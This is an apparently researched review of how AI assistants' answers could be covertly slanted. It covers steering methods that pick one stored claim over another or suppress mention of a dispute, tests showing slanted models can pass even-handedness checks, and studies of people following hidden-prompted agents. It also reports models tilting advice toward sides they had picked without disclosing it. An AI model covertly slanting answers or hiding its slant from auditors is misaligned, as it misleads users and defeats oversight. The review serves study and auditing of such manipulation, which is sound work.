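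A deployer also cannot avoid the problem by leaving the model alone. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia whose authors hold rival sets of beliefs. A small network trained on 10,000 of its articles learned to imitate all of the authors, so it had no consistent view of its own. Setting the network's starting state to the average for one group's articles made it produce that group's claims 89 per cent of the time. This was an early form of choosing a stored claim by setting internal numbers. Without that intervention, the mix of authors in the training data determined how often the network produced each side's claims.

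A commercial model also needs some default. It can decline to pick a side, as most models did on the invention of radio, but it still has to select whose arguments to include and how much space to give each. In the Washington Post's test, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*, Google's Gemini mostly presented both sides, while OpenAI's model mostly presented one. Each of these is a choice about contested claims. The sceptics can fairly say that a model without steering isn't neutral either, and that selection isn't wrong in itself. It is still objectionable to do it secretly or for a purpose that users would reject.

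### The argument from undetected cases

People who take the threat seriously reply that the known incidents came to light because somebody was careless. Grok talked about South Africa to people who had asked about baseball, and the July prompts were on a public website. A competent operator would slant answers only slightly, only on relevant questions, and leave no text. The known cases are therefore a biased sample and can't be used to estimate how common subtle ones are.

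The reply is right about the sample, and the strength of the evidence from a year without exposures depends on how likely exposure is. Suppose ten companies each ran a hidden slant, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of exposure in a given year. The probability that none would be exposed that year is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so a year without exposures would be only weak evidence that the ten slants did not exist. If each company's chance of exposure were 50 per cent, the probability would fall to about one in a thousand, and a year without exposures would be strong evidence. Nobody knows the true chance of exposure, which depends on leaks by employees as well as on what users and auditors notice.

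But this argument can only weaken the case for reassurance. There would also be no known cases if nobody were steering models covertly, so the lack of them is no evidence that it is happening. The same reasoning applies to every other discreet method. A carefully worded system prompt or modest fine-tuning could go unnoticed too, and both are easier for most companies. Personalisation could also introduce a slant that is hard to detect. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that ChatGPT may remember where a user works and take it into account when asked about voting, and that audits typically miss this. If hidden slants exist, many probably don't involve steering.

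Not all the known slants were crude, either. The Washington Post and Convovo found slants by asking many questions and counting the answers, without any leaked text or absurd behaviour to guide them. Their results suggest that outsiders can sometimes find a large slant, though not necessarily a small one, even when they can't say what caused it.

The closest thing to a suspected case is one The Decoder inferred from a change in Grok's answers. Early in 2025, Grok named Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X. In tests that April it no longer did, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggested that the company might be adjusting output probabilities, a kind of logit steering, or fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning seems the more ordinary explanation, and a change in what Grok retrieved from the web or X could have had a similar effect. When someone asked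 for openness about these other controls, Babuschkin answered "Good point". The remedies xAI announced in May included publishing the prompts, but a company could do that and still change the answers by any of these other means.

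## How reliably a stored claim can be selected

Steering usually works on contradictions that researchers have planted in a small model, and less often on facts about real people and places. In the most direct test so far, Pham and colleagues used a method called JUICE to flip models from one of two stored answers to the other. The share of cases that flipped, called the steering success rate, was 84 to 99 per cent for planted contradictions, depending on the model, but only 48 to 78 per cent for real-world ones.

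Most other experiments instead study the choice between what a model remembers and what a document in the prompt states. They show what steering can do in general, but a method that makes a model ignore a document may not help get it to name Popov rather than Marconi.

### Planted and real contradictions

The planted cases come from the fictional biographies described earlier. One subject, Niels Cavalli, attends the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. Pham and colleagues trained four open models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters on the biographies: Llama-3.2-1B, GPT2-XL, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B. In all four, the contradictions raised uncertainty only in the last few layers.

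After this training, the two rival answers had nearly equal probabilities, averaging 43 and 41 per cent in GPT2-XL. Across just five rewordings of the question, GPT2-XL gave both answers for 49 per cent of the people, and the other models did so for 65 to 69 per cent. Many of these conflicts were therefore easy to flip without changing the activations.

For real-world cases, the researchers used DynamicQA, a dataset of static, changing and disputed facts by Marjanović and colleagues. They trained the models on 2,000 passages, half of which had a conflicting version stating the dataset's alternative answer. The people and events are therefore real, but the conflict is still partly planted. The extra training strengthened both answers, whereas in a deployed model one rival claim may be much stronger than the other.

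### How the interventions work

Each component of a model adds its output to a running list of numbers, so the final logit of a token w is roughly a sum:

z_w ≈ b_w + Σ_c δ_c(w)

Here δ_c(w) is the amount that component c adds to the token's logit, and b_w is a constant. Researchers can use this sum to rank attention heads by how strongly each one supports "Ukopnwm" or "Ohfgrgr". Pham and colleagues compared four ways of intervening:

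- **Activation patching** takes activations from a question about someone else, whose university is Ukopnwm without contradiction, and puts them in the same place while the model answers the question about Cavalli.
- **Cross-model patching** takes the replacement activations from a copy of the model trained without the contradictions.
- **Zero ablation** sets the outputs of the heads that support the unwanted answer to zero.
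- **JUICE**, short for "Just Run Twice", records the outputs of the heads that support the wanted answer, then runs the model again with those outputs scaled up, in these tests by a factor of five.

Patching can replace the attention output of a whole layer or of chosen heads only. For each question, the researchers picked the 30 heads that contributed most to each answer, out of the 512 to 1,200 heads in each model. The table gives steering success rates in per cent. The single-layer figures are for cross-model patching at the best layer, and the last column is for JUICE applied only to heads that support one answer but not the other.

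| Model | Single layer, planted | Single layer, real | JUICE, planted | JUICE, real | JUICE, real, one-sided heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 62 | 43 | 92 | 57 | 73 |
| GPT2-XL | 21 | 14 | 96 | 78 | 78 |
| OPT-2.7B | 67 | 30 | 99 | 68 | 87 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59 | 27 | 84 | 48 | 56 |

Patching heads chosen from several layers worked much better than patching one whole layer. In GPT2-XL, for example, cross-model patching flipped 68 per cent of the planted cases with 30 chosen heads, compared with 21 per cent with a whole layer. This comparison doesn't show whether the gain comes from picking individual heads or from reaching several layers. Patching only the top five heads in a layer did worse than patching the whole layer, so the choice between answers seems to depend on many heads.

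Cross-model patching is mainly a research tool, because it needs a second copy of the model that holds only the wanted claim, and an operator with that copy could simply serve it. JUICE needs no second copy, but the researchers chose its attention heads separately for each question and had to know both answers in advance. That would suit an operator who cared about one disputed claim, but would be awkward for slanting a whole subject.

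An average of 48 to 78 per cent may also be misleading for that operator. These models always picked the top-scoring token, so a given prompt either flips or doesn't, and the operator could test the claim first and give up if it failed. However, Pham and colleagues steered each case under only one wording, so a claim that flips in the operator's test might not flip for a user who phrases the question differently.

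### Why real facts resist

Pham and colleagues attribute the gap to the original training data. A fictional university's name appears only where the researchers put it, whereas real names appear throughout the training text in many contexts. As a result, the heads that support one real answer often also support its rival. When the researchers removed heads that contributed strongly to both answers, an average of 7 to 14 remained for planted conflicts and 5 to 11 for real ones.

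Amplifying only the remaining heads helped JUICE in three of the four models and brought its success on real facts to between 56 and 87 per cent. Part of the resistance therefore came from a poor choice of heads. But the same filtering made cross-model patching worse on real facts in every model. In Qwen3-4B, patching's success rate fell from 35 to 15 per cent. Patching seems to need the shared heads to reproduce the wanted answer.

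The scoring may also explain some of the gap. For planted facts, the researchers checked only the first token of the answer, which was enough to identify the university or company. For real facts, they compared the complete answer, which is a harder test.

All the counted flips went from the altered version back to the original. Someone who wanted to promote a less well-documented claim would often need flips in the opposite direction, and these results don't show how well that works.

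An operator's job would be much easier if one set of heads settled all such conflicts. Pham and colleagues looked for such a set by collecting the heads that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the cases, which gave 5 heads in GPT2-XL and up to 27 in the other models. Patching these heads flipped 3 to 29 per cent of real conflicts and 5 to 52 per cent of planted ones. This is evidence against an easily found general mechanism, but the researchers used a coarse threshold and did not search the parts of each layer that earlier research links to recalling facts.

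The researchers ran each experiment once. They argue that this is enough because nothing in the measurement is random. Repeating it on the same trained model should indeed give the same numbers, but a single run can't show how much they would change with newly trained copies or a different sample of facts.

### Memory against supplied text

Many assistants search the web before answering, so a slanted system might also have to disregard a page that contradicts the favoured claim. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, studied this kind of conflict and developed JUICE to restore the true answer when a false statement precedes a factual question. Gemma-2b, a small model from Google, answered correctly 78 per cent of the time with no false statement, 11 per cent after one false sentence, and 0.2 per cent after a persuasive false paragraph. JUICE raised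 the last two figures to 75 and 73 per cent.

A written instruction to rely on memory reached only 30 and 10.5 per cent. Steering did much better, but the models in this test had not been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison probably understates how well prompting can work.

Li and colleagues chose the heads using four examples about capital cities, and the same heads also restored answers about athletes' sports, book authors and company headquarters.

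JUICE runs the model twice because heads do not keep fixed roles. Earlier researchers had sorted them into "memory heads" and "context heads" and switched one group off. Li and colleagues took the four heads whose removal most increased the model's reliance on a short false statement, and found that removing two of them had the opposite effect when the false text was a full paragraph. Interventions also interfered with one another. Silencing the most useful head raised the probability of the true answer from 3 to 12 per cent, and silencing the top three raised it to 24, but silencing the top ten raised it only to 14. Changing an early head alters what later heads receive, so they may behave differently. JUICE avoids this problem by using outputs recorded during the first run, when no heads are changed.

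*Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) describes an older method, SpARE, for making the change itself more precise. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates activations into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. SpARE finds features that accompany answers from memory and others that accompany answers from the supplied text, then removes some of one group and adds some of the other. The paper tests it on NQ-Swap, a dataset of passages in which a false answer replaces the correct one. Steering Llama 3 8B towards memory raised the share of answers that matched its memory from 27 to 48 per cent. Steering it towards the passage raised the share that matched the passage from 43 to 78 per cent.

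A few worked examples in the prompt did nearly as well on that dataset, reaching 44 and 73 per cent. On a second dataset, SpARE made the model follow the passage 92 per cent of the time. With the worked examples, the model did so 52 per cent of the time, less often than with no intervention. Prompting is therefore an adequate substitute for steering only in some cases.

Zhao and colleagues found that every method was less effective at making a model answer from memory than from the supplied text. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) report a similar asymmetry in *To Copy or Not to Copy* for three models with 1 or 2 billion parameters. Getting a model to ignore a document took a push ten times as strong as getting it to copy from one, and worked only when they applied the push at the false name. They could induce copying by pushing at any of several positions, with little loss of fluency.

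In this study, "easier" refers to the size and placement of the push and the resulting loss of fluency, not to a higher success rate. On one set of questions, Gemma2-2B at best recovered the remembered answer in 66 per cent of cases and copied the supplied one in 34 per cent.

### One direction for many conflicts

In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a single direction that shifts a model between memory and supplied text across many kinds of question, which at first seems to contradict the failed search for a general mechanism. To find it, they compared activations for plain questions, such as one about the capital of France, with activations for the same questions after a false statement, such as one that the capital is Lyon. Adding the average difference at one layer pushed the model toward memory, and subtracting it pushed the model toward the text.

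They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the effect varied widely. On NQ-Swap, the share of answers that came from memory rose from 33 to 81 per cent in Gemma-2-9B but only from 46.5 to 55 per cent in Qwen3-8B. These percentages include answers that needed no steering, so they are not directly comparable with the flip rates of Pham and colleagues. As a share of the answers that did not already come from memory, the net gain was about 72 per cent in Gemma, 35 in Llama 3.1 8B, 29 in Mistral-7B and 15 in Qwen. For steering toward the supplied text, the same calculation gives 12 to 30 per cent. JUICE and SpARE usually came within a few points of the new method, and each beat it in some tests.

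Lou and colleagues then applied the direction learned on NQ-Swap, unchanged, to other datasets. In Llama 3.1 8B it raised the share of true answers from 16 to 84 per cent when the false text was an elaborate paragraph. On CounterFact, a dataset of false statements about things like people's occupations and religions, it raised the share only from 36 to 39 per cent. It also helped the model use retrieved documents, raising the score from 62 to 82 per cent on a test with deliberately false passages, but only from 24 to 26 per cent on one closer to ordinary web search.

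The two studies are compatible because they concern different choices. In the factual conflicts from which Lou and colleagues learned their direction, one answer came from memory and the other from the prompt, so a single direction could represent "use the prompt" regardless of the subject. Pairs of stored claims have no such roles in common, so pushing the model toward Marconi wouldn't determine whom it credits with insulin. This would explain why Pham and colleagues had to choose heads separately for each question.

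Some stored claims might still share a role across topics. The current holder of an office is always the newer of two names, and a government's official positions might have something in common across many disputes. A model might therefore have a general direction for "newer" or "official", but neither study looked for one.

It is also unclear how general Lou and colleagues' direction is. They made comparison directions from passages that agreed with the model or were unrelated to the question, so there was no conflict to settle. These directions raised the share of answers from memory on the elaborate paragraphs from 16 to 73 or 74 per cent, compared with 86.5 per cent for a direction based on conflicting passages. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from making the model less sensitive to any supplied text.

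Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, found much weaker transfer in a stricter test. They gave models the same false claim with high authority ("The grass is definitely purple") and low authority (an unverified rumour), and measured how much more often the models followed the high-authority version. They learned an "authority" direction from prompts in which memory and text agreed. Then they swapped the values along this direction between the two versions of each prompt and added up the effects on both.

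On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colour questions closed 9 per cent of the difference between the versions, compared with 57 per cent for a direction learned from questions about materials. The exchange used only values that occur naturally in the model, whereas Lou and colleagues could increase the strength until they found a setting that worked. This may partly explain why transfer was better in their tests, though the two studies also used different directions.

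Shih and colleagues also found that, on questions about countries and states, software could read almost perfectly from the activations whether a claim had high or low authority. But changing this signal at any single layer altered how often the models followed the claim by at most 4 percentage points, so finding where a model represents a distinction does not guarantee a way to control its answers.

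### When two documents disagree

Retrieved pages can also contradict each other, and a model may follow one without mentioning the other. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave two very small models pairs of documents with incompatible answers, for example that Ireland gained independence in 1922 or in 1985. Qwen 0.8B described the disagreement before answering in only 35 per cent of 1,500 answers, even though the prompt asked it to. In 22 per cent it both described the conflict and declined to choose.

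The researchers found a direction at layer 13 that almost perfectly tracks which document the answer will follow. Without steering, the model used the second document in 103 of 200 cases. A push toward that document switched 41 of the other 97 answers to it (about 42 per cent) and one answer the wrong way. A push toward the first document switched 35 of the 103 answers (about 34 per cent) and one the wrong way. Random pushes of the same size left the overall split almost unchanged.

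In Gemma 3 1B, the equivalent push changed only 28 of 960 answers, compared with 2 for a random push. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but steering that fails 97 per cent of the time would be of little use to an operator.

Whether the model mentions the conflict appears to depend on a different signal, which is strongest at layer 17. Assefa and Cho tested 109 cases in which Qwen had concealed the conflict despite instructions to disclose it. Steering toward disclosure made Qwen acknowledge the conflict in up to 29 of them. Adding a second direction, meant to stop the model from settling on one side, raised the total to 46.

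Assefa and Cho warn that someone could reverse the method to suppress disclosure. This matters for questions such as who invented radio, where a covert slant would have to remove the model's usual acknowledgement that the answer is disputed. They think defenders have the advantage, because lasting suppression would need retraining or constant steering and would leave traces. But a deployer can leave steering on, and the traces would be on its own servers. Assefa and Cho did not test suppression, so it is unknown how well it would work.

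### Political positions

Stored facts usually include a name or date whose score an operator can raise, but a political position has no equivalent because a model can express it in many ways. Positions on different subjects tend to go together, though, so one direction may shift many of them. In Tam's experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, the same partisan direction reversed the model's stance on several policies.

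The push also changed the evidence in the answers. When the model completed a sentence about a $15 minimum wage, the leftward version credited the Economic Policy Institute with a finding that about 41 million workers would earn more. The rightward version credited the Cato Institute with an estimate that the average family would lose about $1,200 a year. Steering aimed at a political attitude can therefore also affect which factual claims a reader sees.

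Tam reports examples and broad patterns but no steering success rate, so the results can't be compared with the figures for stored facts. A direction found by the simplest method, taking the difference between the average activations for each party, separated Republican from Democratic tweets much less well than the trained classifier did. Tam concludes that the model represents partisanship along more than one dimension, so any single direction describes it only partly.

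This may be why removing the direction didn't make the model neutral. Without the partisan component, it completed "Medicare for All would" by calling the policy a step back for patient care, but it still leaned left on repealing Obamacare. Anyone using the method to remove a slant would have to check the results topic by topic.

### Damage to other text

Pham and colleagues' success rates measure whether an answer changed, but not what happened to the rest of the model's output. Other researchers have measured some of the damage to that output.

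Lou and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on questions it had answered correctly, with the conflicting passage removed. Steering toward memory reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to between 81 and 98 per cent, depending on the dataset. Steering toward the supplied text reduced it to between 86 and 92 per cent, even though there was no text to follow. A deployer who steered every conversation this way would make the product noticeably worse.

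The margin for error in steering strength can be small. On one dataset, the number of valid answers fell from 1,047 without steering to 749 at the strength Lou and colleagues had chosen, and to 159 when they increased that strength by a quarter. Some answers did not change at any strength they tried. One model had been given text saying that George V Coast is in Africa, and it kept giving that answer even at fifteen times the initial steering strength, although it had stored the correct location, Antarctica.

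Automatic scores can hide this kind of failure. At the highest strengths Farahani and colleagues tested, text quality collapsed completely, yet scores for producing the wanted answer often stayed high because the right name still appeared somewhere in the output. Restoring memory harmed fluency even at moderate strengths, as measured by perplexity, which rises when text is less predictable.

JUICE seems to do less harm, at least on short factual questions. When Li and colleagues used it on prompts that contained no false statement, average accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less in Gemma-2b and Llama 2 7B. This is encouraging for legitimate uses such as resisting misinformation in retrieved pages, but it also suggests that a careful operator could avoid much of the damage that would reveal the steering. The test used one-word answers, so it did not measure the effect on longer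 text.

Political steering also affected answers to some questions not marked as political. When Tam asked the model where in the United States it would be best to move, leftward steering produced Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle, while rightward steering produced Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa. On a question about the American Dream, leftward steering brought up the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates and rightward steering brought up the conservative *Federalist Radio Hour*. Answers about which car to buy and how to power a home showed no partisan change.

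An operator might welcome some of this spillover, since a consistent outlook could look more natural than a sudden opinion about one policy. But it also gives outsiders more places to notice a slant, besides the invented quotations that Tam found. Steering the model only on selected questions would limit the spillover, but the operator would have to recognise those questions however users phrased them.

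### Larger models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind the main commercial assistants. Researchers use small open models because they can read every activation and repeat an experiment at many layers and strengths. Tam cautions that larger models may spread the same information across different layers, as do Assefa and Cho.

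The most relevant exception is an additional test by Lou and colleagues on four larger models trained to follow instructions, using NQ-Swap and a second dataset. For most combinations of model and dataset, a stronger push toward memory tended to produce more answers from memory and fewer from the supplied text. This suggests that activation steering can still work in larger models, but the test covered only the choice between memory and supplied text.

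The small models show no clear trend with size. Farahani and colleagues recovered remembered answers in 25 per cent of cases with a 1-billion-parameter model and in 66 and 74 per cent with two 2-billion-parameter models. They suggest that control may improve with size, but the smallest model also came from a different family.

The results of Pham and colleagues suggest the opposite. Qwen3-4B, the largest and newest of their four models, was the hardest for JUICE to flip on real facts. Using more heads might not help much, because cross-model patching in that model levelled off once it covered about 2 per cent of the heads. The four models also differ in age, design and training data, so the results can't show whether size was the reason. None of these studies tested the choice between two stored claims in a larger model.

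## Whether people notice a slant and follow it

When an AI system favours one of two reasonable options, people mostly go along with it, even professionals choosing within their own specialty. The closest experiment to covert belief selection is *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin from October 2026. They had 50 analysts work for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and secretly flipped a coin to decide which side the agent would take on each open question. On the four analytical questions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if the agent had no influence.

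The task concerned a fictional farming cooperative that sells its members an advisory service. According to 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), the board would subsidise the service if it raised farm productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent, but had not defined productivity. The analysts therefore had to make four choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out with both options:

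- **Outcome:** crop yield per hectare, or yield for each dollar of operating cost.
- **Method:** comparing how enrolled and other farms changed over time, or comparing their levels with statistical adjustments.
- **Coverage:** the farms that enrolled, or the whole membership.
- **Weighting:** every farm equally, or big producers more heavily.

Each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to put it above or below the board's threshold. None of the choices had a correct answer, as with the question of whether the Nile or the Amazon is longer.

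A hidden system prompt assigned the agent a side. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that the prompt also instructed it to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other side. The agent did not deceive anyone, but it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option.

In the main registered estimate, the agent's preference shifted analysts' choices by 72 percentage points. About 86 per cent of analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it, and about 14 per cent chose it when the agent favoured its rival. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60 per cent of the time. In 77 per cent of decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a side. In 39 per cent of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked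 about alternatives.

The coin flip for the final recommendation, whether to expand the service or end it, had a much smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the sides assigned on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common one would have been right 61 per cent of the time. Someone who wants a particular conclusion may therefore do better to slant the assumptions behind it than to have the model argue for it directly.

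### What the analysts noticed

No analyst suspected that someone had assigned the agent a side. When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. KIberblick also reports that the analysts who always followed the agent were as confident as the others.

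The 15 per cent figure is weaker evidence of unawareness than it looks. People who have to justify a method normally give reasons for it without saying where those reasons came from. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they went along with it, and an analyst facing two acceptable methods might well take the suggested one to save time. The report to the board would be the same in both cases, but an analyst who only went along may not hold the reported opinion a week later.

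The trial used a single task with invented data, and the participants knew the methods but not the subject. Just under a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 people had started, which weakens the usual protection against choosing an analysis to suit the results. I doubt that matters for an effect as large as 72 points

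, but it is a reason to be more careful with the smaller estimates.

The task may also have been easy to slant. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, describes it as fairly low in stakes and neutral in values, and suspects that people are harder to influence on matters they care about. The slant also came from written instructions rather than from steering. A prompted agent can build a coherent case and drop it when the data disagree, whereas the steered model in Tam's experiments invented quotations. The trial is therefore evidence of how a well-made slant can affect users, but steering may not produce a slant of that quality.

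KIberblick describes a check in which an agent with no assigned side also showed a slant, picking the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Analysts using the ordinary product would probably have drifted toward those options without anybody intending it.

### Political chatbots

Politics is a harder test because many people already have views. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States chatted with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Hidden text before each message made the model liberal, conservative or neutral. In the first task, people gave their opinions on two obscure topics, such as covenant marriage (a marriage that is harder to dissolve), before and after asking the model about them.

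The researchers compared changes in opinion between people who had a biased model and people who had the neutral one. A coefficient β means that the biased model multiplied the odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction by e^β. For Democrats with the conservative model, β was 0.98 on topics that conservatives support and 1.44 on topics that liberals support, so the odds were about 2.7 and 4.2 times as high. Republicans with the liberal model moved away from the conservative topics (β = -0.79, so the odds were less than half as high). On the liberal topics, the liberal model had no detectable effect on either party, probably because the neutral model also moved both parties in the liberal direction.

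In the second task, people divided a city's spare funds among four services, got the model's feedback and then revised their figures. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and added 5.0 points to education. These are large changes for conversations that averaged five messages.

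In the opinion task, about 81 per cent of people began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6 per cent asked for the model's opinion. The slant reached them through answers to factual questions. The biased and neutral models used similar persuasive techniques but emphasised different things, so the experiment mostly tested the effect of emphasis. The conservative model, for example, focused on security and safety.

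Afterwards, 54 per cent of the people who had used a biased model said it was probably or definitely biased. The analysis left out users of the neutral model who wrongly called it biased, so it is hard to tell how much of this was real detection rather than general suspicion. The bias influenced people who noticed it about as much as people who did not. The groups were small and the researchers could not assign people at random to notice, so this doesn't prove that noticing is no help. People who rated their own knowledge of AI as above average were less affected in one comparison, which Fisher and colleagues treat as a lead for further research. They measured only immediate effects.

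Other experiments use models to try to change people's minds in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, study what makes models persuasive, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than skilled people. This research is relevant to an operator who wants the model to argue a case. It is less informative about a model that only names Popov, because that answer contains no argument.

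### Writing assistants and warnings

A slant can also appear in suggestions for finishing a user's sentence. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced both what people wrote and the attitudes they reported in a survey afterwards.

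In a larger follow-up, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people (*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in March 2026). The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people with felony convictions (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). In the survey after the task, participants' attitudes moved toward the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware that the suggestions were biased.

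Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, which is an eighth of the range. It also reports that opinions shifted even among people who did not accept the suggested text. This does not fit well with the explanation in Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, that people adopt a view because they have written it themselves. Writing may still be part of the cause, since the suggestions had more effect than ready-made arguments did. But if reading the suggestions is enough to shift opinions, the result is more relevant to chatbots, where users mostly read.

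The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that this surprised the team, because earlier research had found that warnings and debriefings can protect people from misinformation. The results may differ because a correction to a false statement gives the reader a specific claim to reject. A biased suggestion about the death penalty may contain nothing false, so a person who knows about the bias still has to work out how far to discount it.

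### Models that tilt advice toward their own side

Models can also tilt advice without any hidden instruction. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six recent models 220 questions with no correct answer, covering public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and how far to trust AI. They first made each model pick a side. Then, in fresh conversations, they posed as a user who had been asked the question, leaned one way and wanted help thinking it through.

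Two other models scored each reply from -4 to 4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the side the model had picked. Call the score s₁ when the user leaned the same way as the model and s₂ when the user leaned the other way. Then:

m = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

d = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

Here m measures how much the model's own side affects its replies, and d measures how much the replies follow the user. Asked whether governments should cancel student debt, Grok 4.6 opened with "No" whichever way the user leaned. In the pair of replies the paper prints, both scored 4, so m is 4 and d is 0. A model that agreed completely with every user would score 4 and -4, so m would be 0 and d would be 4.

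On public policy, Grok's average m was 1.52, while the other five models' averages were between 0.04 and 0.31. Three of those five mostly agreed with the user. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer, gave no verdict in about 88 per cent of their replies. All six models pushed their own side more than four times as hard on moral questions as on policy.

Replies criticised the user's view one-sidedly in 46 per cent of cases when the user disagreed with the model's choice, and in 16 per cent when the user agreed. In 85 per cent of the critical replies, the model presented no view as its own. That figure somewhat overstates how hidden the tilt is, because a user can see that an answer beginning with "No" disagrees with them. Claude Sonnet 5 gave a better example of a covert tilt when asked whether it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay. It offered to test the user's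 opinion whichever way the user leaned, and in both cases moved them toward "acceptable", the side it had picked earlier.

Companies commonly test for political even-handedness by asking a model to argue each side. All six models could do this at nearly full strength. In two of the three open models, steering the activations reversed the advice, yet the models still argued whichever side the researchers requested. A deployer could therefore slant a model's advice and still pass the test.

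This study had no human participants, so it didn't test whether people follow the slanted advice. Pradhan and colleagues cite research by Aldahoul and colleagues suggesting that the effect of an ordinary, unsteered conversation can be too small to detect. They want models to disclose when their own position is shaping the advice, but they don't expect disclosure to remove the influence. They cite Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that labelling a model as sycophantic (inclined to agree with the user) changed what people thought of it without reliably reducing its effect on them.

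### Claims that users can look up

Nobody in these experiments had to choose between two competing factual claims, such as "Marconi invented radio" and "Popov invented radio". The obvious difference is that a user can look up a fact, but looking it up protects less against a competing claim than against an outright falsehood. Someone who has just read that Popov invented radio and searches for "Popov radio" will find plenty of support, and only a more neutral search is likely to bring up Marconi.

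People also have to bother to check. The analysts had the data and an agent that could have run the alternative calculation, but for 39 per cent of the decisions they did not ask what the alternatives were. Checking an inventor's name is quicker than redoing an analysis, so users might do it more often. But most people who ask who invented radio have much less reason to care about the answer than an analyst writing for a board.

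Users who ask a factual question often have no answer in mind, which could make them easier to lead. When Fisher and colleagues looked only at people who had known nothing about the topics, the results were the same. Knowing nothing about a subject does not seem to make people cautious, at least when the subject is a policy.

People also find it hard to judge an answer without seeing the alternative. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes an experiment in which AI agents traded on people's behalf. People with the weaker agent got clearly worse prices, but rated their deals about as fair (4.06) as people with the stronger agent did (4.05). Someone who reads a single answer about a disputed invention similarly has nothing to compare it with, unless the answer mentions the dispute.

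The size of the push matters as well. The experimenters set their assistants firmly to one side, whereas the small logit push in the earlier example only raised a claim from 50 to 62 per cent of answers. Suppose people followed a factual claim as readily as the analysts followed the agent. The share who end up with the favoured claim would then be:

0.14 + 0.72 × 0.62 ≈ 0.59

That is 59 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without the push. Across a million users, the difference would be about 90,000 people, but an experiment with 50 participants would have almost no chance of detecting it. The main number in the calculation comes from a different kind of decision, so the true figure for facts could be much higher or lower.

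Warnings may work better for facts than for opinions. Readers can do little with a general notice that an assistant might be biased, but if they read that historians also credit Marconi, they know exactly what to check. Herdagdelen and colleagues make a related proposal that agents give the best argument for each option or first ask for the user's own view. This would be fairly simple to test on factual questions. Researchers could give people answers that favour one inventor, add the sentence about the dispute for half of them, let everyone search the web, and ask them again a month later who invented radio.

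## What an auditor can find from the answers alone

Users rarely notice a slant, so auditors have to look for it, and most outside auditors can see only what users see. An audit that relies on questions and answers alone is called a black-box audit. Auditors can use one to try to flag individual slanted answers, show that a system is slanted overall, or find which part of the system causes the slant. They do poorly at flagging individual answers and usually can't find the cause, but they can often show an overall slant if they know what to ask and have something to compare the answers with.

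### Flagging a single answer

An auditor with thousands of answers to check might have another language model read each one and flag any that look manipulative. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tests how well this works. It lists ten kinds of "hidden intention", a covert aim that shapes an answer: deliberate vagueness, unearned authority, excessive caution, invented consensus, unsafe computer code, covert advertising, political manipulation, echoing the user's own beliefs, emotional pressure and confident disinformation.

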